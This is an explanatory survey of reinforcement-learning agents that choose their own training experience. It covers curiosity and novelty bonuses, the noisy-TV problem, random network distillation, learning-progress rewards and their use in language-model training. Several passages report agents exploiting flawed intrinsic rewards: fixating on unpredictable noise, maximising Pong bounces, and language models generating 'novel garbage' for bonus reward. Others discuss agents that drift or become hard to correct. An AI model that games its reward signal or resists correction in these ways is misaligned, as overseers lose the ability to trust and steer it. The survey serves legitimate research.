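# Agents that choose their own training experience: why they may pursue novelty or reward unpredictably, and what would regulate them

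## What it means for an agent to choose its own training experience

In self-directed experience selection, a machine learning agent, rather than its developers, decides which situations, tasks or data it learns from next. Examples include a robot that picks which object to practise grasping and a language model that writes its own training exercises. Researchers have studied artificial curiosity, the best-known version of the idea, since the early 1990s. Interest has grown again because several prominent researchers believe that systems that learn from human data are approaching the limits of that data. Choosing what a system learns from is also one of the main ways developers steer it, so letting the agent choose raises questions about safety as well as performance.

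### Reinforcement learning and the selection loop

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The agent is whatever does the acting: a program that plays a video game, the controller of a robot arm, or, as in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a language model whose output text a surrounding program interprets as actions. At each step t the agent meets the world in some state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. Its policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The world then moves to a new state, usually by rules the agent does not know in advance, and the agent receives a reward, which is simply a number, r(sₜ, aₜ). Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward goes up. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write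 the quantity to maximise as

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with the sum running from t = 0 to T.

E is the average over many runs, T is the length of a run, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

The formula doesn't specify where the reward comes from, so the same algorithm will increase either a task reward or an intrinsic reward. A task reward is a score the designers set for doing what they want, such as points in a game. An intrinsic reward is a score the agent computes from its own learning or experience, such as how much an event surprised it.

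An agent can only learn about rewards it has encountered, so it needs to explore, which means taking actions for the information they provide rather than for immediate reward. An agent that finds a small reward early and keeps repeating the same moves will never discover a larger reward two rooms away. The simplest way to explore is to take an occasional random action. More directed methods give the agent an intrinsic reward for going where it knows little.

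Every reinforcement learner influences its own data to some extent, since its actions determine which states it sees. In ordinary training, though, the developers fix the game, the levels, the reward, and the moment when learning stops. Selection becomes self-directed by degrees, as more of these decisions pass to the agent. A household robot with a free hour at night can illustrate the loop:

1. The robot chooses an experience. It compares how badly it predicted the movement of each kitchen drawer last time, and picks the worst.
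2. It acts, pulling the handle with whatever grip its current policy produces.
3. It observes the result. The drawer jams, the sensors record this, and the robot computes a reward.
4. It updates. The learning algorithm changes the numbers inside its neural network a little.
5. It chooses again, and this time the updated network does the choosing.

The last step differs from textbook training, in which developers supply a fixed distribution of examples D and the algorithm searches for the parameters θ (the adjustable numbers in the network) that give the smallest average error on D. In the loop above, the data of round k come from a distribution D(θₖ) that depends on the current parameters, and the learning rule U produces θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, data from D(θₖ)). A mistake can therefore keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. For example, if a sensor fault makes one drawer look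 perfectly predictable, the robot stops visiting that drawer and gathers no data that would expose the fault.

"Choose" means that a computation inside the system, not a person, determines the next training input. It doesn't imply that the system has a will. "Update" also has a broad meaning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, count any adaptation from experience as learning, whether it changes a network's weights or only the text in the model's context. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, for example, one model reflects on past attempts and writes a new prompt for a second model, which changes the second model's behavior while its weights stay frozen.

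### The usual pipeline and the case for replacing it

At present people do most of this work. Engineers collect and filter the data, design a reward or error measure for each stage of training, order the stages, measure the results and adjust the process. Dupoux and colleagues compare this to an assembly line and say that AI has "outsourced" learning to human experts. Their standard example is the large language model, which goes through a huge phase of predicting the next word and then a separate phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They write that such models "learn essentially *nothing*" once deployed.

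Dupoux and colleagues begin their objection with what they call domain mismatch. Developers optimise a system on a fixed set of data, and the system is then used in a world that differs from that data, "with unpredictable consequences". A larger training set does not solve this, because real life always contains rare cases and keeps changing. Retraining on data from the intended use helps, but it needs experts every time and is not guaranteed to work. Animals deal with the same problem by learning from whatever their surroundings offer. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child, listen to an adult or stop and daydream, switching between these without anyone scheduling it. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot select their own training data, switch between ways of learning or sense their own performance. They propose an internal controller, System M,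 to do all three. Developers would then handcraft only the environments and a measure of success over the agent's whole lifetime.

Silver and Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, make a similar recommendation because they worry that human data is running out. They argue that most of the data that could improve a strong agent has been used or soon will be, and that existing human data doesn't contain theorems yet to be discovered. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. The result is impressive, but the case is unusually favourable because the proving system could mechanically check every proof AlphaProof generated, and the robot in the kitchen has no comparable way to check what it learns.

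### Three claims to keep apart

Dupoux and colleagues support autonomous learning but warn of its risks. Besides over-trust by users and the moral status of agents with something like pain, they name two risks that are relevant here. One is a tension between adaptability and controllability, because the more freedom a system has to explore and learn, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to the objectives its designers intended. They call the other alignment hacking. Evolution shaped animals for reproductive fitness, but animals act on internal stand-ins for fitness, such as exploration and play. When such a signal no longer fits the animal's surroundings, it can lead to addiction or self-harm. Artificial agents that rely on similar signals "may face analogous vulnerabilities".

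Worries of this kind, often expressed as a general unease about autonomous learners, contain three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false.

The agent may optimise the wrong signal. This is the addiction case, with task reward in place of fitness and an intrinsic reward in place of play. Dupoux and colleagues argue by analogy with animals and report no experiment on an artificial agent, so the analogy identifies a possible failure but not how often it occurs. Still, there is reason to expect self-directed selection to worsen the effects of a flawed signal. In the usual pipeline, a flawed score misgrades examples that someone else picked, but an agent that uses the same score to select its experience will seek out the situations where the flaw raises the score most.

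An agent's path may be hard to predict even when its reward has no faults. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned from games against itself, and Silver and Sutton credit it with fundamentally new strategies that nobody had specified and that changed how people play. Such unpredictability is less welcome in an agent that acts outside a board game, because testers need some idea of what to test for. The unwelcome form is drift, in which continued learning changes the agent's behaviour in ways that nobody chose. In the interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver proposes developing such agents inside simulations, where "we can actually see what kind of behavior emerges". This lets developers observe behaviour instead of forecasting it, but only the behaviour that the simulation happens to bring out.

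The agent may be hard to correct, even after people notice that something is wrong. Silver and Sutton concede that agents pursuing long-term goals over extended periods give humans "fewer opportunities" to step in, and that systems may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking. They also offer the best-known reply. In their design, a reward function combines signals from the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep when the goal is fitness, and the user's feedback keeps adjusting the combination. People can then often correct a misaligned reward gradually. If an agent were told to make paperclips, people would show concern and the reward would change long before the agent had used up the Earth. Silver and Sutton add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

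Changing the reward to correct a problem works only if people notice the problem while it is still small, the damage so far is reversible, and the agent keeps responding to the new reward. Silver and Sutton point to a further safeguard: experiments in the physical world take time, which naturally slows self-improvement. This holds for drug trials, but much less for agents that learn from code or mathematics, as AlphaProof's hundred million proofs suggest.

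Each claim needs different evidence. Comparing the agent's own score with what the designers wanted shows whether a signal is wrong. To measure unpredictability, one can run the same agent several times from the same start and see how far the runs diverge, or ask the developers for a forecast and check it. The only way to test whether an agent can be corrected is to try correcting it. An agent can predictably pursue the wrong thing, and one with a sound reward can still break something irreplaceable while it explores.

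"Regulation" here mainly means control over the learning process, rather than law. That control can be inside or outside the agent. A regulator is a part of the agent that decides when the agent learns, from what, and with which reward. A gate is an outside check that experience, actions or updates must pass before they take effect. In the kitchen, a regulator might end practice on a drawer once the robot has stopped improving, while a gate might lock the knife drawer or hold back each night's update until a person has tested it. Dupoux and colleagues suggest some of both, saying that developers may need to audit the internal controller and be able to constrain it.

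### How far such agents exist at the end of 2026

Dupoux and colleagues judge, without giving a derivation, that fully autonomous, broad learners are "probably decades away". Silver and Sutton, writing a year earlier, called the transition to learning from experience "imminent" and held that existing technology provides a sufficient foundation. They disagree less than it seems, since the transition can begin long before anyone builds a machine that learns as broadly as a child.

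Investors have backed the more optimistic view. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* gives the company's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reported that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and is committed to reaching that goal through reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton has founded Oak Lab in Toronto with Khurram Javed. The two want agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* puts it. In Sutton's design, *The Oak Architecture*, the agent learns continually and also sets itself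 subtasks based on features it has constructed. These are all statements of intent and do not show that such an agent works.

Deployed products still have little say in their training experience. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes the reasoning models that companies use as systems that do not learn continuously and that staff must guide repeatedly, like new employees. Mark Girolami, Devotion's chief scientist, who has a commercial interest in this view, attributes the problem mainly to how people design and deploy the models, and not necessarily to a basic limit of the architecture. Research prototypes have moved a little further. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a robot's world model, which LeCun helped develop, that predicts the consequences of actions and responds to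 mismatches with its surroundings while it plans. Adapting in this way does not require a system to choose what it encounters.

Self-directed selection in the stricter sense has advanced most in the training of language models. *SWE-growth* (2026), a paper on software-engineering agents, lists a family of systems in which models take separate roles, some proposing tasks and others solving them. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes CuES, which uses a curiosity signal to find and organise training tasks in environments that have none, and DreamGym, which generates tasks that challenge the current policy and favours those whose outcomes vary most. People still write the rules that score the tasks, and they start and stop the training runs.

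Some agents now do parts of the engineers' job as well. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), an agent decides which data a small language model will train on, with no instruction about which training strategy to use. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it added solutions from a stronger model, GPT-4.1, and the small model's score fell from 96.9% to 94.5%. The agent then went back to using the small model's own correct answers. It made this sensible decision without human help, although it was training another model and had a clear test score to guide it. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), however, even powerful agents struggled to manage training until the researchers gave them tools that packaged human experts' best practices.

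## Rewards for novelty and surprise

The agent in *Pioneer Agent* had a test score that exposed a bad choice of data. An agent exploring an unfamiliar building or game often has nothing of the kind, because the task reward arrives only at the end, if at all. Designers fill the gap with a novelty bonus, an intrinsic reward that is larger for situations the agent has rarely met or predicts badly. The agent then learns from the sum

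rₜ = eₜ + iₜ,

where eₜ is the task reward at step t and iₜ is the bonus. With eₜ removed, novelty alone drives the agent. The bonus should shrink as the agent gets to know a place, so that it moves on to somewhere else. The methods differ in how they measure familiarity, and their best-known failure occurs when the measure never registers any.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus needs only a tally. The agent records n(s), the number of times it has visited state s, and receives either

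i = 1/n(s) or i = 1/√n(s).

The bonus depends on which state the agent is in, and it is larger for states the agent has rarely visited. It shrinks automatically with repeated visits. The first visit to a state earns 1 under either formula, while the hundredth earns 0.01 under the first formula and 0.1 under the second.

Counting visits to each state works in a small grid of squares but breaks down with camera images, because an agent will meet most states at most once, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. A robot that looks at the same drawer in slightly different light has technically reached a new state. Pseudo-counts are one way around this. The agent trains a model to estimate how probable each observation is, given everything seen so far, and derives a count from how much the estimate changes after a new observation. Seeing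 a drawer at noon then also adds to the count for the same drawer in evening light.

### Paying for prediction errors

A different approach rewards the agent when it wrongly predicts what will happen next. The idea dates from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, but most later work builds on the version in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017). The paper first rejects the obvious version, in which the agent predicts every pixel of its next camera image. An agent watching leaves in a breeze could never predict each leaf's position, so it would keep earning reward for watching them, even though they are irrelevant to what it does.

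Their agent predicts a compressed description of the image instead, a list of numbers written φ(s) and known as features. The method has four steps:

1. An inverse model receives the features of two consecutive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess shapes the features. Leaves don't help to identify the action, so the network has no reason to encode them.
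2. A forward model receives the current features φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ, and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
3. The agent acts, observes the result and receives the bonus iₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², which is the squared distance between prediction and outcome, scaled by a constant η.
4. Both models train on the new observation, so the same event should earn less next time.

The inputs are two observations and the action between them. The agent gets the bonus when the consequences of its actions surprise it, and the bonus should stop once the forward model has learned those consequences.

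Pathak and colleagues tested the method in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game in which the agent had to find a vest in nine connected rooms. When the vest was 270 steps away by the best route, the standard learning algorithm never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. At 350 steps, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs. When the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise, the curious agent still got a perfect score, but a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. However, the agent's actions did not affect the noise in this test.

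Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. On the third level, it covered an average distance of about 319 without further training, but only about 97 after more curiosity-only training there. The agent had reached an obstacle it could not pass, and because everything before the obstacle was already familiar, it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degenerated. The researchers compare this to boredom. An agent can therefore lose skills it already had even when the bonus fades as intended.

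### How far curiosity alone got

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the largest early test of curiosity without any task reward, reported in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They rewarded agents for prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game score only to evaluate the agents. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn a good deal about winning from knowing when it has died.

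The curious agent scored more points than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games when it used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when it used features from a random, untrained network. The appendix gives about 71% and 67% for most of the training period. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent learning from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

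Burda and colleagues attribute much of this to the games' design. In *Breakout*, a ball knocks out bricks, and each missing brick makes the pattern harder to predict, so the agent scores points as a by-product of looking for surprises. Death returns the player to the start of the game, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well, so it learns to avoid dying. Game designers usually show players new things when they play well, so curiosity can replace the score as the agent's reward.

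When novelty and points don't coincide, a curiosity-driven agent pursues something other than the score. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, it could do worse than random play. In *Pong* it learned to maximise the number of bounces rather than its score. When both players were curiosity-driven, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator. These results bear on the claim that such agents may optimise the wrong signal, because the good scores came from an overlap between novelty and points that human designers had built in. That overlap isn't guaranteed in other settings, such as a kitchen or a company network.

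### The noisy TV

Prediction error is a useful measure of novelty only if it goes away with practice. Suppose an agent can flip a fair coin, coded as 0 or 1, and receives its squared prediction error as a reward. Even the best prediction, 0.5, gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, because the outcome is irreducible noise, randomness that no amount of learning can predict.

Suppose the agent can also visit a room it can learn, where the error starts at 1 and halves with each visit. The rewards are then 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The room gives more reward than the coin on the first two visits, the same on the third and less from the fourth on. Its total reward never exceeds 2, which the coin gives in eight flips. An agent that maximises this reward will learn the room and then keep flipping the coin. A better prediction model would not help, since it would only use up the reward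 from learnable places sooner.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a screen showing static. Burda and colleagues point out that if the reward is the surprise −log p(next observation | current observation, action), even an agent with a perfect model receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how random it is. The agent will therefore seek out the most random transitions. The paper also notes that this can happen without true randomness, because prediction error also persists when a network is too small to model some complicated machinery or a camera cannot see the relevant part.

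The same study tested the thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the first room, and the goal, worth a reward of 1, was in the room furthest away. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. Agents trained on the goal reward alone never found the goal in any trial, while agents that also received the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, both with inverse-model features and with random ones, though after long enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

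The inverse model had worked despite white noise, but it failed here because the agent could change the picture with a remote control. Features that keep whatever the agent can influence will also keep that picture.

Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in their ordinary games, but their later paper on random network distillation describes one in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The agent oscillated between two rooms. The game repeated the player's previous action at random moments, so an agent at a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through. With this bonus added to the game score, the agent finished at 400 points, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus.

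### Random network distillation

Random network distillation was the same paper's answer to this problem. It keeps prediction error as the reward but changes what the agent has to predict, so that the right answer is never random. It works as follows:

1. The designers create a target network f with random weights and never train it. For any observation x it outputs a fixed, meaningless list of numbers, f(x).
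2. A second network, the predictor f̂, tries to reproduce that list.
3. When the agent meets observation x, it receives the bonus i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
4. The predictor trains on the observations the agent has collected, so its error falls for those and for similar ones.

The predictor takes a single observation as input, without an action, and does not forecast the future. The agent receives a bonus for observations unlike those the predictor has trained on, and the bonus should disappear once the predictor matches the target on them. To test whether the error tracks familiarity, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit.

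This deals with the coin. The target network gives one fixed answer for heads and one for tails, the predictor soon learns both, and the bonus drops towards zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent reached a mean score of 8,152 when it received both the game score and the bonus, above the human average of 4,753. Without any game score, agents on this bonus consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. (They also took to playing with dangerous objects, which are rare in the experience of an agent that usually avoids them.)

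It is hard to predict when the bonus will stop, though. As *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) observes, the bonus is a distance with no natural unit, and how fast it fades depends on the details of how the network trains. Nobody can work out in advance what bonus the hundredth visit will give under random network distillation, as they could if the bonus depended only on the visit count.

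This method also fails if a television draws from thousands of photographs. Unlike a coin, which has only two faces, the television keeps showing images the predictor has never seen, and each one earns a new bonus. Counting fails in the same way if every image counts as a new state. This may explain why researchers disagree about counting. Pathak and colleagues list it among the methods that can leave agents stuck on noise, while later work found that it reliably avoided noisy TVs in simple grid worlds, where noise is more likely to repeat.

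### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, tried a more direct repair: estimate how much of the error is irreducible, and don't pay for that part. Their prediction network has two outputs, a forecast ŝ of the next observation and an estimate σ̂² of how far the outcome will scatter around it. For each number in the observation the reward is

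i = (s − ŝ)² − η σ̂²,

averaged over all the numbers, where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. For the coin, the error is 0.25 and the correct noise estimate is also 0.25. With η = 1 the coin pays nothing, and the learnable room wins on every visit.

The network has to learn σ̂² without anyone labelling which events are random. It does so by minimising

½ (s − ŝ)²/σ̂² + (λ/2) log σ̂².

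A high noise estimate shrinks the first term, even when the error is large, but increases the second. For an error that never goes away, the estimate that minimizes the loss is the squared error divided by λ. With λ = 1, this estimate is correct for the coin. With λ = 2, it is only 0.125, so half the coin's reward remains, and the room's reward falls below that from the fifth visit on.

Noise subtraction worked in several tests. In grid worlds of four and six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. This television greatly reduced the number of states an ordinary curious agent visited but barely affected the noise-subtracting agent. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. The noise-subtracting agent outperformed every alternative, including random network distillation,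 which was also distracted by the noise. Without the television, both random network distillation and inverse-model curiosity did better than noise subtraction on pixels.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap that no one had added on purpose. In *Bank Heist*, a getaway car drives through mazes to rob banks, and the banks move to random places each time the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent with inverse-model curiosity kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. It scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze. Adding noise subtraction made the agent explore more but score worse, so judging by score alone would have made the trapped agent seem the better explorer.

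The method needs a good noise estimate, but the estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar territory, where a curious agent is supposed to go. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the method is not guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from ignorance. If the network wrongly attributes all of the initial error in the learnable room to noise, the agent gets no reward for visiting the room and may never return to correct the estimate, like the kitchen robot with the faulty sensor. In the six-room grid world, performance also depended on careful tuning of λ.

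### Recent tests

Despite these fixes, Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem. They retested the older methods against a new one based on learning progress. In one experiment, the agent drove a car in a valley where the only rewards were at three randomly placed points. An extra control froze the car and showed the agent random numbers when switched on. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached.

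| Method | Cells reached without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The exact ranking is less certain than the broad result that every older method lost about a third or more of its coverage, because Hou and colleagues were testing their own method against its rivals, with five runs each. Noise subtraction did poorly even without noise, so the television explains only part of its low score. In a separate test on images of digits, noise subtraction rewarded random transitions more than predictable ones until its reward for the random ones fell to zero, which took about 400 training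 steps, compared with about 150 for learning progress.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found a milder effect when it put a noisy TV in one room of a small grid world. An agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that learned to reach a specified goal, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. The first agent also visited 91% of all states, against 36% for the second, but only because each random picture counted as a separate state. New methods still have to pass this kind of test. For example, *CIG* (2026) evaluates its exploration bonus in worlds where the agent controls when the noise changes but not what appears.

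### Novelty bonuses in language models

Researchers now use the same bonuses to train language models, usually on mathematics problems where a program can check the final answer. Without a novelty bonus, this training tends to make a model repeat the few lines of reasoning that already work. The bonus is meant to keep the model trying others.

Count-based bonuses adapt badly to language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, converted each written solution into a short code and counted how often each code came up. Most solutions landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts barely distinguished different lines of reasoning. Camera images have the opposite problem, because everything looks new. Prediction-based bonuses carry over more easily, but they need extra networks, which *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes as a significant complication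 at scale. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) reduces the work by applying a predictor and a target to each complete answer instead of to every token (a word fragment from which a model builds its text).

Dai and colleagues chose a cheaper signal, the model's surprise at its own answer. For an answer of T tokens the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | o₍<t₎, q),

where q is the question, oₜ is the token at position t and o₍<t₎ is the text before it. The less probable the model finds the tokens it has just produced, the larger the bonus. Here the model can generate the noise itself. If it picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would earn about 11.5 per token indefinitely, however often it did so, because the average payment equals the randomness of its own choices.

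Dai and colleagues warn that an unconstrained bonus might reward improbable, low-quality answers. They cap the bonus at a fixed fraction of the reward for correctness, so it cannot turn a penalty into a gain, and they reduce its weight as training proceeds. With these limits, the method scored about three points higher than standard training on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Other researchers give no bonus to wrong answers. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures surprise with a frozen earlier copy of the model, and compares each correct answer only with other correct answers to the same problem. Because the copy is frozen, the standard doesn't shift as the model changes, and repetition alone never makes an answer less surprising. An answer loses its bonus only when it is no more surprising than the other correct ones.

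Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the old failure persists, in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. They applied random network distillation to the internal activity of language models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When they gave the bonus to all answers, training became unstable, because a model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage". This is the noisy TV problem in text, since there are endless kinds of nonsense and each is new to the predictor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers removed that incentive, because the checker rejects nonsense.

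Adding the bonus directly to a model's ordinary training also caused a second kind of damage. The model's answers became more varied, but the bonus slightly lowered its mathematics results and reduced its scores on tests of general knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a reward for correct mathematics covers only a small part of a language model's knowledge, so it cannot detect or repair losses elsewhere. They avoided the damage by giving the bonus to a separate explorer model that they never intended to deploy. They then trained a second model, without the bonus, on a filtered selection of the explorer's correct solutions. Their models are small by current standards, and the filter needs problems whose answers a program can check.

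## Rewards for learning progress

A novelty bonus pays for error, whether or not practice can reduce it. A reward for learning progress pays for the reduction. The agent keeps a record of its errors on each task and computes

progress = average error in an older window − average error in a recent window.

A fair coin produces the same average error in both windows, so the agent gets no reward for watching it or for doing a task it has already mastered. The reward goes to whatever the agent is currently getting better at. The formula also works with success rates if the subtraction is reversed.

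### From surprise to improvement

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) explained why he no longer wanted to reward an agent for prediction errors themselves. One reason was the problem now called the noisy TV. Another was that he wanted agents to learn easy things before hard ones, and the size of an error doesn't show how much practice would remove it.

His agent has a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and a confidence module, which learns how wrong the world model usually is in each situation. After every action, both modules train on the outcome. The agent then receives

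iₜ = ĉ(before training) − ĉ(after training),

where ĉ is the estimated error for the situation it has just met. If the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the reward is 0.05. For a coin the estimate soon settles, and later revisions up and down cancel out. Schmidhuber tested the method in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random. The world model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than it did when the agent explored at random.

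He later widened the idea from prediction to compression. According to *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a short explanation of the past usually captures a regularity that also helps to predict the future, so any agent with goals has a reason to compress its history. Schmidhuber (2010) accordingly makes improvement in the agent's predictor or compressor its intrinsic reward. Compression progress is the number of bits the agent needs to store its history before learning, minus the number it needs for the same history afterwards. Suppose the history is 1,000 signals from a lamp that alternates between on and off. Stored one by one, they take 1,000 bits. An agent that discovers the rule might need only 50, and it earns the difference of 950 once. A record of 1,000 coin flips takes about 1,000 bits before and after. (The count has to include the length of the rule, or the agent could memorise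 the flips and treat the list as a rule.)

### How the 2007 algorithm works

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a reward that would work on a physical robot. They point out that a robot rewarded for prediction errors might keep running fast into a wall because the bounce is unpredictable.

Measuring progress with a single running average of all errors doesn't work either. Suppose a robot's average error is 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.2 when it tracks a moving light. If it switches from gripping to tracking, its overall error falls by 0.6 although it has learned nothing, so it gets a reward for changing activity. The robot needs to compare like with like, and nobody has told it which situations are alike. Oudeyer and colleagues solved this with an algorithm named Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity:

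1. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers, with its sensor readings, the action it chose and what it sensed next.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds more than a set number, the robot splits it in two, at the cut that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own small prediction program. After an action, the robot adds the squared prediction error to that region's list.
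4. The region's progress is L = ē(t − 15) − ē(t), where ē(t) averages roughly the last 25 errors on its list. The clock t advances only when the robot acts in that region, so it can leave and return without mixing activities.
5. To choose an action, the robot draws up a list of candidates, finds the region each belongs to and takes the one whose region has the highest current L. Some of the time, typically 35%, it acts at random instead.

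A first test used a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds near a toy. Some sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict because it was always about zero. Others made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. The rest made the toy move at random. The robot first concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, then moved on to those that made it stand still, and rarely made those that moved it at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the distance to the still toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random, although it was slower at the beginning, while it was concentrating on the easier sounds.

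### The playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then placed a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. (*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes the set-up with an adult robot beside the learner as a teacher.) The robot could turn its head, bite while crouching and hit with a leg. Five numbers, such as the angle of the head and the strength of the blow, determined each action. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, in the robot's mouth, or swinging in front of it. The robot wasn't programmed with the fact that biting works only on a toy within reach, and it got no reward for biting or hitting anything.

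In the run the researchers describe in detail, the robot began with random actions and then spent a period just moving its head. Next it bit in all directions, then hit in all directions. It went back to looking, this time around one of the objects. Then it bit the toy it could bite, and finally hit the toy it could hit. Each period of concentration ended as the robot stopped making progress in that activity.

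A real run took nearly a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. The robot reached a period of repeatedly successful biting in every run, and of repeatedly successful hitting in 78%. Only 34% of runs followed the full expected sequence, in which looking comes first and aimless biting and hitting come before the successful versions. No two runs were alike, and in a few the robot took a very different route, for example hitting the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else. Its designers could forecast the usual direction of development but not the order in which a particular robot would acquire its skills, even with only five action settings, three yes-or-no sensors and toys that came to rest before each new action.

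### When a skill gets worse

The algorithm measures signed progress, so a falling error counts as positive and a rising one as negative. Many later systems use absolute progress, the size of the change in either direction. The choice matters when a skill declines. Suppose an agent has three tasks to choose from:

| Task | Older error | Recent error | Signed progress | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
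| A, which the agent is learning | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Irreducible noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A task the agent is forgetting | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

With signed progress, the agent picks A. The forgotten task ranks last, below the noise, so an agent choosing between the noise and the forgotten task would watch a coin instead of relearning the task. With absolute progress, the forgotten task ties with A, and the agent divides its practice between them. Oudeyer and colleagues had less need for absolute progress because they gave each region a separate predictor, partly to prevent forgetting. In a single neural network, training on one task can easily damage performance on another.

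Absolute progress creates a different problem if the agent receives it as a reward. Suppose the agent lets an error rise from 0.1 to 0.3 and then brings it back to 0.1. Signed progress over this cycle adds up to zero, but absolute progress adds up to 0.4, so the agent could earn reward indefinitely by forgetting and relearning the same thing. In 1991, Schmidhuber suggested a variant that rewarded the absolute size of the expected change in the model's output. The recent systems described below mostly avoid the problem because they use absolute progress only to decide what the agent practises, while the agent's own reward comes from completing the task.

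### How noise comes back

These examples assume that the agent knows its average error, but in practice it estimates the average from a limited number of attempts. If a fair coin decides success at a task, the true success rate is always 50%. An agent that compares its last 20 attempts with the 20 before them will still see the success rate in each window vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 0.11. The difference between the two rates has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 0.16. The average absolute difference, which the agent measures as absolute progress, is about 0.13 even though the agent learns nothing.

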